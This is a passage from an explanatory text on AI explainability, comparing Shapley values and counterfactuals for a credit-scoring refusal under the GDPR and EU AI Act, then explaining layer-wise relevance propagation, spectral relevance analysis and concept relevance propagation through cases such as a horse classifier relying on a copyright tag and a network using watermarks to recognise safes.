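- income first: income moves the score from 60 to 55 (−5), then the address moves it from 55 to 30 (−25).

The averages are

φ(address) = (−10 − 25) / 2 = −17.5

φ(income) = (−20 − 5) / 2 = −12.5

and together they account for the full loss of 30 points. Lloyd Shapley, the mathematician after whom the value is named, proved in 1953 that this is the only division with four properties: the contributions add up to the total, interchangeable features get equal shares, a feature that never changes anything gets zero, and if the total is itself a sum of two scores, so are the contributions.

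A counterfactual explanation instead describes a change to the input, usually as small as possible, that would have produced another result. To find one, a program alters the applicant's data, runs the model again and keeps the smallest changes that turn a refusal into an acceptance. Here there are two such changes, and either would have been enough. With a longer address history the applicant would have had 55 points, and with a higher income 50.

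The applicant would struggle to learn this from the Shapley values. If she reads that her address lowered her score by 17.5 points, she will naturally add them back, get 47.5, and conclude that she would have failed anyway. Doing the same for income gives 42.5. Both totals are too low, because the two faults together take off 15 more points than they would separately, and the Shapley values split those 15 points equally between them. The arithmetic is correct, but Shapley values only divide the lost points between the faults, and the applicant wants to know what would have prevented the refusal.

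The values also do not depend on the pass mark. If it were 52, a higher income alone would no longer be enough for acceptance, but the contributions would still be −17.5 and −12.5. The company could instead apply the method to the decision, with 1 for acceptance and 0 for refusal. At the actual pass mark, the address and the income would each contribute −0.5, so the address would no longer look more important.

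The choice of baseline matters even more. Suppose the company compares the applicant with typical customers who also have low incomes. The baseline becomes 55, and her address accounts for the whole loss of 25 points. Her income contributes zero because it is no different from theirs, although a higher income would have got her the contract. Both sets of numbers are correct for their baselines, but an applicant who receives only the numbers cannot tell that the company could have chosen a different baseline.

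### Which explanation meets the Court's test

The counterfactual fits the legal requirement more closely than the Shapley values do. It is almost exactly what the Court of Justice said the Vienna court could accept, and it helps a person contest a decision. Suppose the applicant has lived in the same flat for ten years but the company has recorded six months. She could find the mistake by using her separate right to see her own data, and the counterfactual would show her that she was refused because of it. She could then demand a new decision, which she might not bother to do if she had only the Shapley values.

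But a single counterfactual can technically meet the test and still leave her badly informed. The company could truthfully report only that she would have passed with a higher income, without mentioning the address. With dozens of inputs, there may be hundreds of such statements, and someone has to choose which to report. A rule that favours small changes doesn't settle which, since it is unclear whether another year at an address is a smaller change than another €200 of monthly income. A change she can't make, such as being ten years younger, is no use to her as advice, though it may be just what she needs for a discrimination complaint.

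A counterfactual also omits any input it leaves unchanged, whereas the Court wanted the person to understand which data the company had used. Shapley values do better here because they cover every input. An adequate answer to the invented applicant would therefore list the data in her file and explain that she was refused because she had both a short address history and a low income, and that she would have passed with only one of them. The company could say this in two sentences without numbers. For a model with many interacting inputs, it would have to leave something out, and the Court gave little guidance on what to omit.

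A company can compute both explanations by querying its model, without revealing the formula, so a trade-secret defence is harder to sustain. The defence still has some basis, because applicants who pooled enough counterfactuals could begin to reconstruct the formula, much as Rudin and colleagues did with the published COMPAS scores.

### The AI Act's duties to explain

The EU AI Act adds two duties. In both, the provider is the organisation that develops an AI system or has it developed, and the deployer is the organisation that uses it. If CK's case arose under the Act, D&B would probably be the provider and the phone operator the deployer.

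| Provision | Who must explain | To whom | What |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | Controller | The person whose data it processed | The procedure and principles actually applied |
| AI Act, Article 13 | Provider | Deployer | How to interpret the system's output and use it appropriately |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Deployer | The person affected by the decision | The system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements |

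Article 13, in the text adopted in 2024, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that deployers can interpret their output. Providers must also supply instructions that cover the system's accuracy, its known risks and, where applicable, its ability to provide information that helps explain an output. Article 13 is meant to ensure that the phone operator's staff know what a score of 30 means before they act on it, but it gives the refused customer nothing directly.

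Article 86 of the AI Act gives people such as the customer a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" in some cases. Under the current wording, in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, the decision they face must be based on the output of certain high-risk systems and have legal or similarly significant effects, and they must consider it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The systems are those listed in Annex III, except those for critical infrastructure. Leaseurope, a trade association for the leasing industry, notes that systems for judging people's creditworthiness count as high-risk.

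Someone in CK's position would still rely on the GDPR, because Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right. Article 86 matters more when a person makes the final decision. If a recruiter reads an AI system's ranking of candidates and then chooses whom to interview, that decision may fall outside the GDPR's rule on solely automated decisions. Article 86 should cover decisions based "mainly" on a system's output, according to the recital quoted by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. But the GDPR covers automated scoring of any kind, including a formula that adds up a few facts with equal weights, which might not count as an AI system.

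In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council of the European Union, 2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the first three sections of the Act's Chapter III, which include Article 13. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to Annex III systems such as credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk systems that are products, or safety components of products, covered by certain EU safety laws.

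The right to an explanation in Article 86 already formally applies. The Act's general starting date is 2 August 2026, and the Omnibus did not postpone Chapter IX, which contains Article 86. Holistic AI's *Article 113* reproduces the amended provision, and its list of exceptions mentions neither Article 86 nor Chapter IX. Before the Omnibus, a consumer manual from the Austrian Ministry of Social Affairs (2025) also gave 2 August 2026 as the starting date.

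Article 86 may have almost no practical effect until December 2027, because it depends on the term "high-risk" and the rules that classify systems as high-risk are among those the Omnibus postponed. A deployer could argue that no system has that legal status yet. The amended Article 111 poses a greater difficulty. For high-risk systems already on the market when Chapter III begins to apply, the Act binds "operators", which include deployers, only if the system's design changes significantly from that date on. Read literally, this exempts every credit-scoring system in use today. An applicant could reply that the exemption exists to spare providers from redesigning and recertifying old products, as the Omnibus's recital presents it, and that answering a customer's question requires no redesign. That seems the more sensible reading of the purpose, but the wording favours the deployer. Systems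 intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

If the applicant is right, there might be 16 months in which a deployer owed its customers an explanation under Article 86 but the provider did not yet have to give the deployer the information covered by Article 13. Unless its contract required the scoring company to supply that information, a phone operator that buys in its scores could hardly explain them.

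There is little guidance on what an explanation must contain. A companion manual for businesses from the Austrian Ministry of Social Affairs (2025) says that Article 86 gives no detailed instructions on how to comply. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, the European Commission published draft guidelines in May 2026, but these concern which systems are high-risk. In January 2026 the European consumer organisation BEUC had asked for guidelines on Article 86 itself. BEUC's *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) argues that the Dun & Bradstreet judgment should also govern Article 86, since Article 86 and the GDPR provision in that case both use the word "meaningful" and both exist to let people exercise other rights. The argument is reasonable, although the Court was interpreting only the GDPR, which requires an explanation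 of the logic involved, while Article 86 requires the "main elements" of a decision.

### What the applicant needs and what an auditor needs

BEUC wants an explanation to enable consumers to identify breaches of the AI Act, and suggests that it could reveal that a system used biased data or that nobody had properly validated it. That is too much to expect from an explanation of one decision. In the invented example, suppose that recent immigrants usually have short address histories. A newcomer with a low income gets 30 points and a refusal, while a long-settled resident with the same income gets 55 and a contract. The newcomer can learn from the explanation that a longer address history would have helped, but not how many other newcomers the company refused or whether short address histories actually predict unpaid bills.

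An auditor needs those figures, and calculating them requires scores and repayment records for many applicants, along with information about the groups they belong to. An auditor would learn little from one customer's letter of explanation. An auditor would also want to see how the faults combine. With two yes-or-no features, four queries give the score for every combination. With 20 features there are 2²⁰ combinations, about a million, and a list of all their scores would be no use to an applicant. The exact Shapley calculation for one applicant may need every combination, so software usually estimates the values from a sample.

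The two also differ in how they can check what a company tells them. CK had to trust D&B's account until it contradicted the refusal. An auditor with access to the scoring software could run her data through it and see whether the result matched. The expert in Vienna tried to give CK a similar test using the list of other people's scores, but those people also have a right to privacy. The Court of Justice ruled that such material must go to the authority or court instead. Data protection authorities could carry out the check because they can demand all the information they need from a company and their staff are bound to secrecy.

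It is less clear whether they must. The Vienna court asked whether an authority or court should independently verify that the company's explanation was accurate. The Court of Justice answered that the authority or court must weigh the competing rights and decide how much the applicant may see. An explanation has to describe the procedure "actually applied", but the Court did not say who should check this.

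## The horse classifier that relied on a caption: layer-wise relevance propagation

An auditor with access to the whole model does not have to rely on the company's account of how it works. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) calculates an explanation from the model's weights and activations. It passes an output score backwards through the model and divides it among the inputs. For a picture, the result is a heatmap. Researchers used LRP to discover that a program recognised horses partly by a line of small print in the corner of the photograph.

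Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, compared two classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of 9,963 photographs long used as a computer vision benchmark. The classifiers had to detect 20 kinds of object, such as horses, boats and sofas. One was a deep neural network trained first on ImageNet, a much larger collection, and then on PASCAL pictures. The other was a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that compares small patches of a greyscale picture with 256 typical patches and records the differences for eight areas (the whole picture, three strips and four quarters). It then adds up these numbers using learned weights.

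The network was clearly better on many classes. Its average precision for sheep was 74%, against 50% for the Fisher vector classifier. A model scores 100% on this measure if it ranks every picture with a sheep above every picture without one. For horses, the figures were 81.6% and 80.5%, so an auditor with only these results would have thought the two models about equally good at finding horses.

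### A tag on a fifth of the horse pictures

In the heatmaps, the network's relevance lay mostly on the horse and its rider. In some pictures, nearly all of the Fisher vector classifier's relevance lay in the bottom left corner, which contained a source tag, a small copyright notice. Bach, Montavon and colleagues (2015) had first reported this in *Analyzing Classifiers*. The tagged pictures came from one horse-themed image site and made up about 20% of the horse pictures in the collection, but apparently nobody had noticed.

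Lapuschkin and colleagues then removed the tag from a horse picture. The Fisher vector classifier no longer detected a horse, while the network's output hardly changed. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car in a meadow, the Fisher vector classifier detected a horse. Beyond these individual examples, the researchers compared tagged and untagged horse pictures in the test set. The Fisher vector classifier detected horses in a considerably larger share of the tagged pictures, while the tag made little difference to the network.

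A spurious feature predicts the right answer in the data without being a valid reason for it. Researchers call a model that relies on one a Clever Hans predictor, after a horse that could supposedly do arithmetic and understand human language. According to *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a careful examination showed that Hans was responding to his questioners' facial expressions and could not answer when he couldn't see their faces.

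Test accuracy did not reveal the fault because the tag was on about a fifth of the horse pictures in both the training set and the test set. Developers hold back test pictures to catch a model that has merely memorised its training pictures. This classifier had learned a pattern that also held in the test set, so relying on the tag raised its score. Suppose such a classifier recognises 80 of 100 horse pictures in the test set, 20 of them only because of a tag. Without tags it would recognise 60, but no test on the same collection would show this unless someone removed the tags.

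The tag was not the only problem. Many of the other horse pictures came from show-jumping events, and the classifier used the hurdles as evidence of a horse. To measure such habits across all 20 classes, Bach, Montavon and colleagues calculated

μ = average relevance per pixel outside the object / average relevance per pixel inside it,

using the boxes that PASCAL's annotators had drawn around each object. The ratio was especially high for the Fisher vector classifier on boats and aeroplanes, because it relied on water and sky. Given a picture of a shipwreck on land, it predicted an aeroplane. Water is a better reason than a copyright notice, since most boats are in fact on water, and whether it is good enough depends on the job. A harbour camera could perhaps use this classifier, but a boatyard could not.

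Lapuschkin and colleagues suggest two reasons why the network did better. The Fisher vector classifier used separate features for each area of the picture, so it could easily learn to associate something in the bottom left with horses. The network had already learned general-purpose filters from ImageNet, whose categories include zebras and sorrel horses, so it had less need for shortcuts in a small dataset.

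They also used LRP on a network that scored higher than humans at an Atari pinball game. Its heatmaps showed almost no relevance on the flippers. The network controlled the ball entirely by nudging the table, gently enough to avoid the game's penalty for tilting. The game allows this, so it is a fault only if someone wants the score to reflect skill at real pinball, where such nudging would tilt the table.

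### How LRP divides a score

Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) introduced LRP in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*. Relevance is the share of the output score that the method assigns to a neuron or an input. The main requirement is conservation, which means that the relevances in every layer add up to the output score:

f(x) = sum of relevances in the last hidden layer = … = sum of relevances of the inputs.

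Conservation alone allows many different divisions. One could, for instance, give every input a share with the same sign as the output, but then no part of a picture could ever count against the answer. Bach, Binder and colleagues therefore proposed dividing each neuron's relevance in proportion to what its inputs contributed. If input i has the value xᵢ and reaches neuron j through the weight wᵢⱼ, its contribution is zᵢⱼ = xᵢ × wᵢⱼ. With zⱼ as the sum of all contributions to neuron j, the relevance that flows back from j to i is

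R(i from j) = (zᵢⱼ / zⱼ) × Rⱼ.

Layer-wise relevance propagation starts with the output, whose relevance is its score, and works back one layer at a time. A neuron's relevance is the sum of the relevance passed back to it by the neurons it feeds.

A small network shows the steps. It has two inputs, x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 2, and two hidden neurons:

- h₁ = 2x₁ + 0.5x₂ = 2 + 1 = 3
- h₂ = x₁ + x₂ = 1 + 2 = 3
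- output = h₁ + 2h₂ = 3 + 6 = 9

The output has a relevance of 9. The first hidden neuron, h₁, contributed 3 of this and the second, h₂, contributed 6, so those are their relevances. Two thirds of h₁ came from x₁ and one third from x₂, while one third of h₂ came from x₁ and two thirds from x₂.

| | From h₁ | From h₂ | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 2/3 × 3 = 2 | 1/3 × 6 = 2 | 4 |
| x₂ | 1/3 × 3 = 1 | 2/3 × 6 = 4 | 5 |
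| Total | 3 | 6 | 9 |

For a colour picture of 227 by 227 pixels, the same procedure produces 154,587 relevances, three for each pixel. The software adds up each pixel's three relevances and colours the pixel according to the total.

The relevances are not the gradients but the gradients multiplied by the inputs. The small network computes 4x₁ + 2.5x₂, so its gradients are 4 and 2.5, and the relevances are 4 × 1 = 4 and 2.5 × 2 = 5. A slight change to x₁ would affect the output more than the same change to x₂, although x₂ contributed more to the 9 points. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) notes that the basic rule generally reduces to something like this multiplication in networks whose neurons replace negative sums with zero. Going back layer by layer has the advantage that one can use different rules at different layers.

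Lapuschkin and colleagues compared a version of LRP with modified rules to gradients on a network that learned to play Breakout, a game in which a ball knocks bricks out of a wall. Good players dig a tunnel at one side and send the ball through it, so that it bounces around above the wall. As the network learned to do this, LRP assigned more relevance to the tunnel area. The gradient maps did not highlight the tunnel, so nobody could have used them to follow the change in strategy.

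### Why the basic rule needs changes

Conservation is only approximate when neurons add constants. If the second hidden neuron in the example added a constant of 1, the output would be 11, but the inputs would still get a total of 9. The constant would account for the other 2, which the software can leave out or spread over the inputs.

Contributions that nearly cancel are a more serious problem. Suppose a neuron has a relevance of 1 and receives contributions of 5 and −4.9. Their sum is 0.1, so the basic rule multiplies each contribution by 10 and assigns relevances of 50 and −49. These still add up to 1, but on a heatmap the two inputs would make everything else hard to see. Researchers have therefore proposed several other rules, which divide the same relevance very differently.

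| Rule | What it does | Relevance of the two inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | Divides in proportion to the contributions | 50 and −49 |
| Epsilon (ε = 0.9) | Moves the denominator away from zero by ε | 5 and −4.9 |
| Alpha-beta (α = 2, β = −1) | Divides α times the relevance among the positive contributions and β times among the negative ones | 2 and −1 |
| Z-plus | Counts only positive contributions | 1 and 0 |
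| Gamma (γ = 1) | Increases positive weights by a factor of 1 + γ first | 1.96 and −0.96 |
| Flat | Gives every input the same share | 0.5 and 0.5 |

The gamma row assumes that the inputs are positive. With the epsilon rule, the relevances add up to only 0.1, because the added term absorbs the other 0.9. The other rules in the table conserve the total, though the alpha-beta rule does so only if α and β add up to 1. Some papers, including *Analyzing Classifiers*, write β with the opposite sign. The w-squared rule distributes relevance in proportion to the squared weights and ignores the input values. Lapuschkin and colleagues used it for the first layer of the Atari networks, because black pixels have a value of zero and would otherwise receive no relevance.

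There is no agreed way to choose among these rules. *Relative Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (2025) recommends the gamma rule for the layers nearest the picture, where it makes the map smoother. It also states that users have to adjust the settings, the mixture of rules or both to suit the dataset. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) instead assigns the gamma rule to the upper layers. It reports that a mixture of rules reflects the model's behaviour better than any single rule, but also that under some rules an input with no effect on the output can still receive relevance.

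For the Fisher vector classifier, Bach, Montavon and colleagues chose the epsilon rule with ε = 100, even though it breaks conservation, because its maps did best in a test. They made random changes to the parts of a picture, starting with those with the most relevance, and measured how quickly the classifier's score fell. It fell faster than when they changed the parts in a random order. This is some evidence that the maps are faithful, although a random order is a weak baseline.

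An auditor who receives a heatmap should therefore ask which rules and settings produced it. The auditor can also keep the model fixed and vary only the rule, as *Graph neural network explanations reveal a topological signature of disease-associated hubs* (2026) does with models that classify networks of connected points. A bright spot that disappears under another reasonable rule is weak evidence. The finding about the horse tag does not depend on the choice of rule, because cutting the tag out and pasting it in changed the classifier's answers. Testing those edits required only querying the classifier, but LRP had suggested which edits to try.

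### Sorting the maps by computer

Inspecting thousands of heatmaps one by one is impractical for a person. Lapuschkin and colleagues therefore developed spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), which sorts heatmaps into groups so that an auditor can inspect a few from each.

1. LRP produces a heatmap for every picture of a class, such as all the horses.
2. The software shrinks each heatmap to the same small size, for instance a grid of 20 by 20 squares, by adding up the relevance in each square.
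3. It links each heatmap to the ones most similar to it.
4. It calculates how many well-separated groups the links form, and assigns each heatmap to a group.
5. A person looks at the groups and works out what the heatmaps in each have in common.

The fourth step uses a matrix called the graph Laplacian. Its diagonal holds the total strength of each heatmap's links, and the other entries hold the negative of the link strength between each pair. The matrix has one eigenvalue of zero for every group that has no links to the rest. Suppose links of strength 1 join four heatmaps into two separate pairs. The eigenvalues are 0, 0, 2 and 2, and the two zeros indicate two groups. Real groups usually have some links between them. If a link of strength 0.1 joins the two pairs, the eigenvalues become about 0, 0.1, 2 and 2.1. Only one is exactly zero, but the jump from 0.1 to 2 still indicates two groups.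 SpRAy looks for such jumps, called eigengaps, in a standardised version of the matrix.

SpRAy found four groups among the Fisher vector classifier's heatmaps for horse pictures. The relevance lay on a horse and rider in one group, on hurdles and other show-jumping equipment in another, and on the source tag in the remaining two. The photographs themselves formed only one dense group, so sorting them by appearance would not have exposed the tag. The network's heatmaps also formed only one dense group.

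Bach, Montavon and colleagues found the horse tag by looking at heatmaps, four years before the SpRAy analysis, so for horses SpRAy only confirmed a known fault. *Spectral relevance analysis*, a web page of Fraunhofer HHI, the German institute where several of the researchers worked, presents the tag as a discovery made with SpRAy.

SpRAy's result for aeroplanes is more impressive, because it exposed a fault in the neural network that had seemed much better. People had already inspected the network's heatmaps for all 20 classes without noticing the fault. SpRAy picked out a small group of aeroplane pictures whose relevance lay along the top and bottom edges. The network could only accept square pictures, so the researchers had filled the missing space by repeating the pixels at the border. In aeroplane pictures this usually produced plain strips of blue, which the network had learned to treat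 as evidence of an aeroplane. The strips added to the score, but the network still recognised aeroplanes mainly by the aeroplanes themselves.

SpRAy depends on differences between heatmaps, so if a model used the same spurious feature in every picture of a class, the heatmaps might form a single group and nothing would stand out. Someone must also recognise what the members of a group have in common. The approach has still proved useful on larger collections. Anders, Weber and colleagues built on it to study flaws in ImageNet, a set of photographs of faces and a set of skin lesion images. They also proposed ways to suppress a spurious feature, such as adding layers to the network that block it.

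### What a heatmap leaves open

SpRAy split the heatmaps that highlighted the horse tag into two groups because the tag appeared in different positions in upright and wide pictures. The classifier was presumably responding to the same thing in both, but a heatmap shows only where the relevant pixels are.

The heatmaps did not show what the models had detected in the highlighted areas, so the researchers had to find out by other means. For aeroplanes, the heatmaps highlighted the edges of the picture, where the network might have been responding to the colour blue, the lack of detail or the repeated pixels. Lapuschkin and colleagues tried five other ways of making the pictures square: mirroring the picture at its edges, cropping it, and filling the space with sky blue, a single random colour or random noise. All five lowered the aeroplane score. Noise lowered it most, a random colour less,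 and sky blue much less still. The network therefore seems to have learned to associate aeroplanes with plain borders, especially blue ones.

The tests on the horse tag showed that it was enough to make the classifier detect a horse, but not which property of the tag mattered. The classifier might have relied on those particular letters or responded to any small text in that corner. If it responded to small text in general, deleting one site's tag from the training pictures would not fix the problem.

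It is even harder to tell which features a classifier uses when the relevance lies on the right object. On pictures of sheep, the heatmaps of both classifiers highlighted the animal. Bach, Montavon and colleagues concluded that the Fisher vector classifier had used the texture of the wool and the network the outline of the body, because the network's relevance was concentrated along the edge. This is a plausible interpretation of where the relevance fell, but still an interpretation. A woolly blanket might fool a classifier that relies on texture, and an auditor who saw only that the heatmap covered the sheep would have no reason to test one. To distinguish wool from outline directly, the auditor would need a separate map for each pattern the model has learned. Concept relevance propagation, an extension of LRP, tries to provide these maps.

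## The watermark in pictures of safes: concept relevance propagation

Concept relevance propagation (CRP) draws a separate heatmap for each pattern that a layer of the network has learned to detect, and adds example pictures so that a person can work out what the pattern is. Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2023) introduced the method in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*. They used it to show that a popular image network recognised safes partly by a watermark, and that the part of the network that detected this watermark also responded to watermarks on pictures of whistles, mops and can openers.

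### One heatmap for each channel

A channel's filter has the same weights at every position in the picture, so it responds to the same pattern everywhere. In its simplest form, CRP assumes that each channel represents one concept, meaning a pattern that a person can name, such as fur or a watermark. The later layers of VGG-16, the network used in most of Achtibat and colleagues' examples, have 512 channels each.

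LRP assigns relevance to every neuron on its way from the output to the pixels, so adding up the relevance within a channel shows how much that channel mattered. Researchers had mostly ignored these intermediate values because they didn't know what the channels stood for. At the pixels, LRP also adds together everything that arrived through the different channels. CRP keeps the channels apart:

1. Run the picture through the network and choose an output, such as the score for "dog".
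2. Choose a layer and one or more of its channels, such as a channel that responds to fur.
3. Pass the relevance of the output backwards, as in LRP. At the chosen layer, set the relevance of all the other channels to zero.
4. Continue down to the pixels. The result is a conditional map, which shows where the chosen channels found evidence for "dog".
5. Add up the relevance in the map to get the channels' contribution to the score.

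The formula is the LRP rule with one extra factor:

R(i from j) = (zᵢⱼ / zⱼ) × mⱼ × Rⱼ.

As before, zᵢⱼ is what input i contributed to neuron j, and zⱼ is the sum of those contributions. Rⱼ is the relevance that has reached neuron j from the layers above. The new factor mⱼ is 1 if neuron j belongs to a chosen channel and 0 otherwise. In layers where the user has chosen no channels, mⱼ is 1 for every neuron.

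The small network from the horse section had an output of 9, of which the hidden neuron h₁ contributed 3 and h₂ contributed 6. If each hidden neuron counts as a channel, CRP gives these relevances:

| Channels kept | x₁ | x₂ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| h₁ only | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| h₂ only | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Both (ordinary LRP) | 4 | 5 | 9 |

The ordinary result of 4 and 5 suggests that the inputs mattered about equally. The conditional results show that h₁ depended mainly on x₁ and h₂ mainly on x₂.

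Relevance can pass through any of the channels the user keeps in one layer, but if the user sets conditions in different layers, it has to satisfy all of them. For example, a map for "dog" at the output and "fur" in an earlier layer shows only the fur that contributed to the "dog" output.

The totals can correct a false impression from an ordinary heatmap. In one of Achtibat and colleagues' pictures, fur contributed more to the score for "dog" than the eye did, although the eye stood out on the heatmap. For example, if the fur contributed 60 points spread over 6,000 pixels and the eye contributed 10 points over 100 pixels, the fur would contribute six times as much in total. The eye would still stand out because the heatmap colours individual pixels, and each eye pixel would have ten times the relevance of a fur pixel.

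CRP, like LRP, requires a choice of propagation rules. Achtibat and colleagues used the epsilon rule for the layers nearest the output, the z-plus rule for most of the others and the flat rule for the first. The z-plus rule counts only positive contributions, so a conditional map made with it shows what raised a channel's activation but not what lowered it.

The researchers tested whether the most relevant channels mattered by setting chann​el activations to zero in a late layer of VGG-16, using 250 pictures that the network had classified confidently. Zeroing the 14 most relevant of the 512 channels lowered the network's confidence by 85% on average, and zeroing the top 20 lowered it by 95%. When the researchers started with the least relevant channels instead, its confidence stayed high until only about four channels remained. This is good evidence that the ranking reflects the network's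 computation, at least for pictures it classifies confidently.

### Finding out what a channel detects

A conditional map shows where a channel's pattern contributed, but someone still has to identify the pattern. The usual method is to collect the pictures that activate the channel most strongly and look for what they have in common. This can mislead, because a strong activation may have no effect later in the network.

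Suppose a later neuron computes max(0, x₁ − 2x₂), where x₁ and x₂ are the activations of two channels.

| Picture | x₁ | x₂ | Later neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 4 | max(0, −3) = 0 |
| B | 3 | 1 | max(0, 1) = 1 |

Picture A activates the first channel more strongly than picture B does. But the later neuron's output is zero for picture A, so no relevance flows back through it. Picture B is therefore the better example of how the network uses the channel through this neuron.

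Relevance maximization (RelMax) therefore ranks pictures by the channel's relevance, either summed over all positions or taken at the position where it is highest. The software then crops each picture to the area that could have influenced the neuron and blacks out the parts with little relevance. Cropping matters because people notice details that the channel did not respond to. One example shows a bird with a striking red dot on its head, but the channel had responded to the stripes on its breast. Achtibat and colleagues admit in a footnote that such details distracted them too.

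Channel 350 in one layer of VGG-16 shows how far the two rankings can differ. Eight of the ten classes that activated it most on average were kinds of car, and the other two were bananas and artichokes. The classes for which it was most relevant were alligators, limousines and crocodiles. The network apparently used the channel to detect the coarse pattern of reptile skin, which artichokes share. In the picture for which the channel was most relevant, of an alligator, it ranked second in its layer and accounted for 5.1% of all relevance. In the picture that activated it most, of an ambulance, it ranked 27th and accounted for 0.8%.

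Something similar happened with colours in the first layer of a network for classifying birds. Two channels responded most strongly to green, but RelMax pictures and a conditional map on a bird with yellow feathers showed that one of them mattered mainly for detecting yellow. An auditor who saw only the most activating pictures would probably have called both channels "green".

RelMax has its own bias toward pictures that the network classifies confidently, because the relevance starts from the output score. The resulting examples show how the network ordinarily uses a channel on a particular collection of pictures. An auditor worried about unusual inputs might learn more from the most activating pictures, and Achtibat and colleagues recommend looking at both sets.

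### How the network recognised a woodpecker

The bird classifier was a ResNet-34, a deeper network than VGG-16, trained to distinguish 200 species. It correctly identified a photograph of a Northern Flicker, a woodpecker. The ordinary heatmap highlighted the head, especially the black eye and a red stripe. This was not very informative, because heatmaps for this kind of task highlight the head or upper body of almost any bird. The heatmap also did not show whether the colour or the shape of the stripe had mattered.

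Achtibat and colleagues examined the five most relevant channels in one layer and named them after looking at their RelMax pictures.

| Channel | Name | Where on the bird |
|---|---|---|
| 210 and 130 | Dots | Torso |
| 10 | Red spot | Head, and to a lesser extent the tail |
| 187 | Black eyes | Head |
| 19 | Elongated dots and stripes | Wings |

The dotted texture contributed most to the classification, although the heatmap had highlighted the head. A birdwatcher would probably accept this reason, since the flicker has a spotted underside.

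Naming the channels was difficult at first, because the RelMax pictures came from the bird collection and often showed whole birds of the same species. Such birds share many features besides the one the channel detects, so the researchers added pictures from ImageNet. These had less in common, which made it easier to see that channel 130 responded to dots about three pixels wide.

A *concept atlas* combines the conditional maps into one picture. The software divides the photograph into patches of similar pixels, adds up each channel's relevance in every patch, and colours the patch according to the channel with the highest total. Dots in another colour mark the channel with the second-highest total. In the atlas of the flicker, "red spot" and "black eyes" dominated the head, and the two "dots" channels dominated most of the upper body. "Red spot" ranked second in the tail, where the bird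 has a red stripe that a viewer could easily miss.

A *concept composition graph* instead breaks one concept down into simpler ones from earlier layers. The software passes a channel's relevance back one layer and adds up what each channel there receives. In the small network, h₂ passes 2 of its 6 points to x₁ and 4 to x₂, so a graph would show branches of 33% and 67%. To trace relevance back further, the software needs a separate backward pass for each branch, because otherwise relevance from different branches mixes again.

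Achtibat and colleagues drew such a graph for a picture of a bee-eater, a colourful bird, which VGG-16 had recognised partly through a channel they named "animal on branch". This channel depended on earlier channels for horizontal wood and brown knobbly surfaces, and for colourful feathers and threads. In a picture of a leopard, a channel named "animal in dry grassland" depended mostly on channels for vegetation, and partly on one for spots. This matters to an auditor because a classifier that relies on grass may fail to recognise a leopard in a zoo. But each graph describes only one picture, and the same channel may depend on other features in another.

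### Watermarks on safes, whistles and mops

The watermark was in a picture from ImageNet's "safe" class, and the network was a publicly available, pretrained version of VGG-16. Its heatmap highlighted a horizontal band across the middle of the picture, where the watermark was. In the horse tag case, a heatmap had likewise shown researchers only which part of the picture mattered to the classification.

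Achtibat and colleagues instead added up the relevance of each channel within the band, for one of the later layers. The six most relevant channels were 203, 361, 483, 454, 414 and 486. The pictures that activated these channels most strongly showed white strokes, and for channel 361 they included spider webs and whiskers. Nothing in them suggested a watermark, but the RelMax pictures mostly showed white lettering.

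Next, Achtibat and colleagues switched off the 20 channels with the most relevance in the band, one after another, and recorded the network's confidence in the four most likely classes. The lettering had helped the network recognise the safe but was not decisive. They concluded that the network also relied on valid features and worked correctly on safes without watermarks.

The first part of that conclusion is well supported. In the earlier test on a closely related network, switching off the 20 channels most relevant across the whole picture nearly eliminated the network's confidence. Here the researchers chose the 20 channels for their relevance in the band, and the network evidently still had other evidence for the safe. But a test on one picture cannot show that the network works correctly on safes in general. Zeroing a channel also removes its response to every other white line in the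 picture, and channels outside the 20 may still respond to the watermark. Erasing the watermarks from many pictures of safes and rerunning the network would test the claim more directly and require only black-box access.

The same kind of test gave a worse result for a picture of a man in swimming trunks, standing in water. The five most relevant channels in the layer responded to his upper body, skin, hair and the water, but none responded to the trunks. When the researchers switched off the channels for bare skin, the network's confidence in "swimming trunks" fell quickly. Most people in swimming trunks show a lot of skin, so this shortcut would work on most photographs, but it could fail on a picture of trunks in a shop.

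Researchers can also test a channel's influence by changing its activations rather than switching it off. Achtibat and colleagues also trained VGG-16 to classify photographs of skin lesions, some of which showed colourful plasters (band-aids) next to the lesion. CRP identified a channel that responded to the plasters. The researchers copied the activations produced by a plaster into the network while it processed 160 pictures without one. On average, the score for harmless moles rose most, and the score for melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, apparently fell most. In some cases the network's answer changed. When they replaced the activations for plasters with those for bare skin in 25 other pictures, the score for harmless moles fell. A plaster in the photograph could therefore make the network more likely to miss a melanoma.

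Once an auditor has found a suspicious channel, a reverse search shows where else the network uses it. The software calculates the channel's relevance for pictures of every class and ranks the classes. For channel 361, the classes near the top included "whistle", "mop", "screw", "mosquito net" and "can opener", as well as "safe". Many of their pictures had similar watermarks, and the conditional maps confirmed that the relevance lay on the lettering. Achtibat and colleagues suggest that people who checked the collection had missed the watermarks because some are hard to see.

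The reverse search showed that a single fault affected many classes. Spectral relevance analysis, which was used to find the blue borders in the aeroplane pictures, sorts the heatmaps of one class at a time. An auditor using it would have had to discover the watermark separately for safes, whistles and mops, and might have treated it as a minor oddity of each class.

### Why deleting the channel is a poor repair

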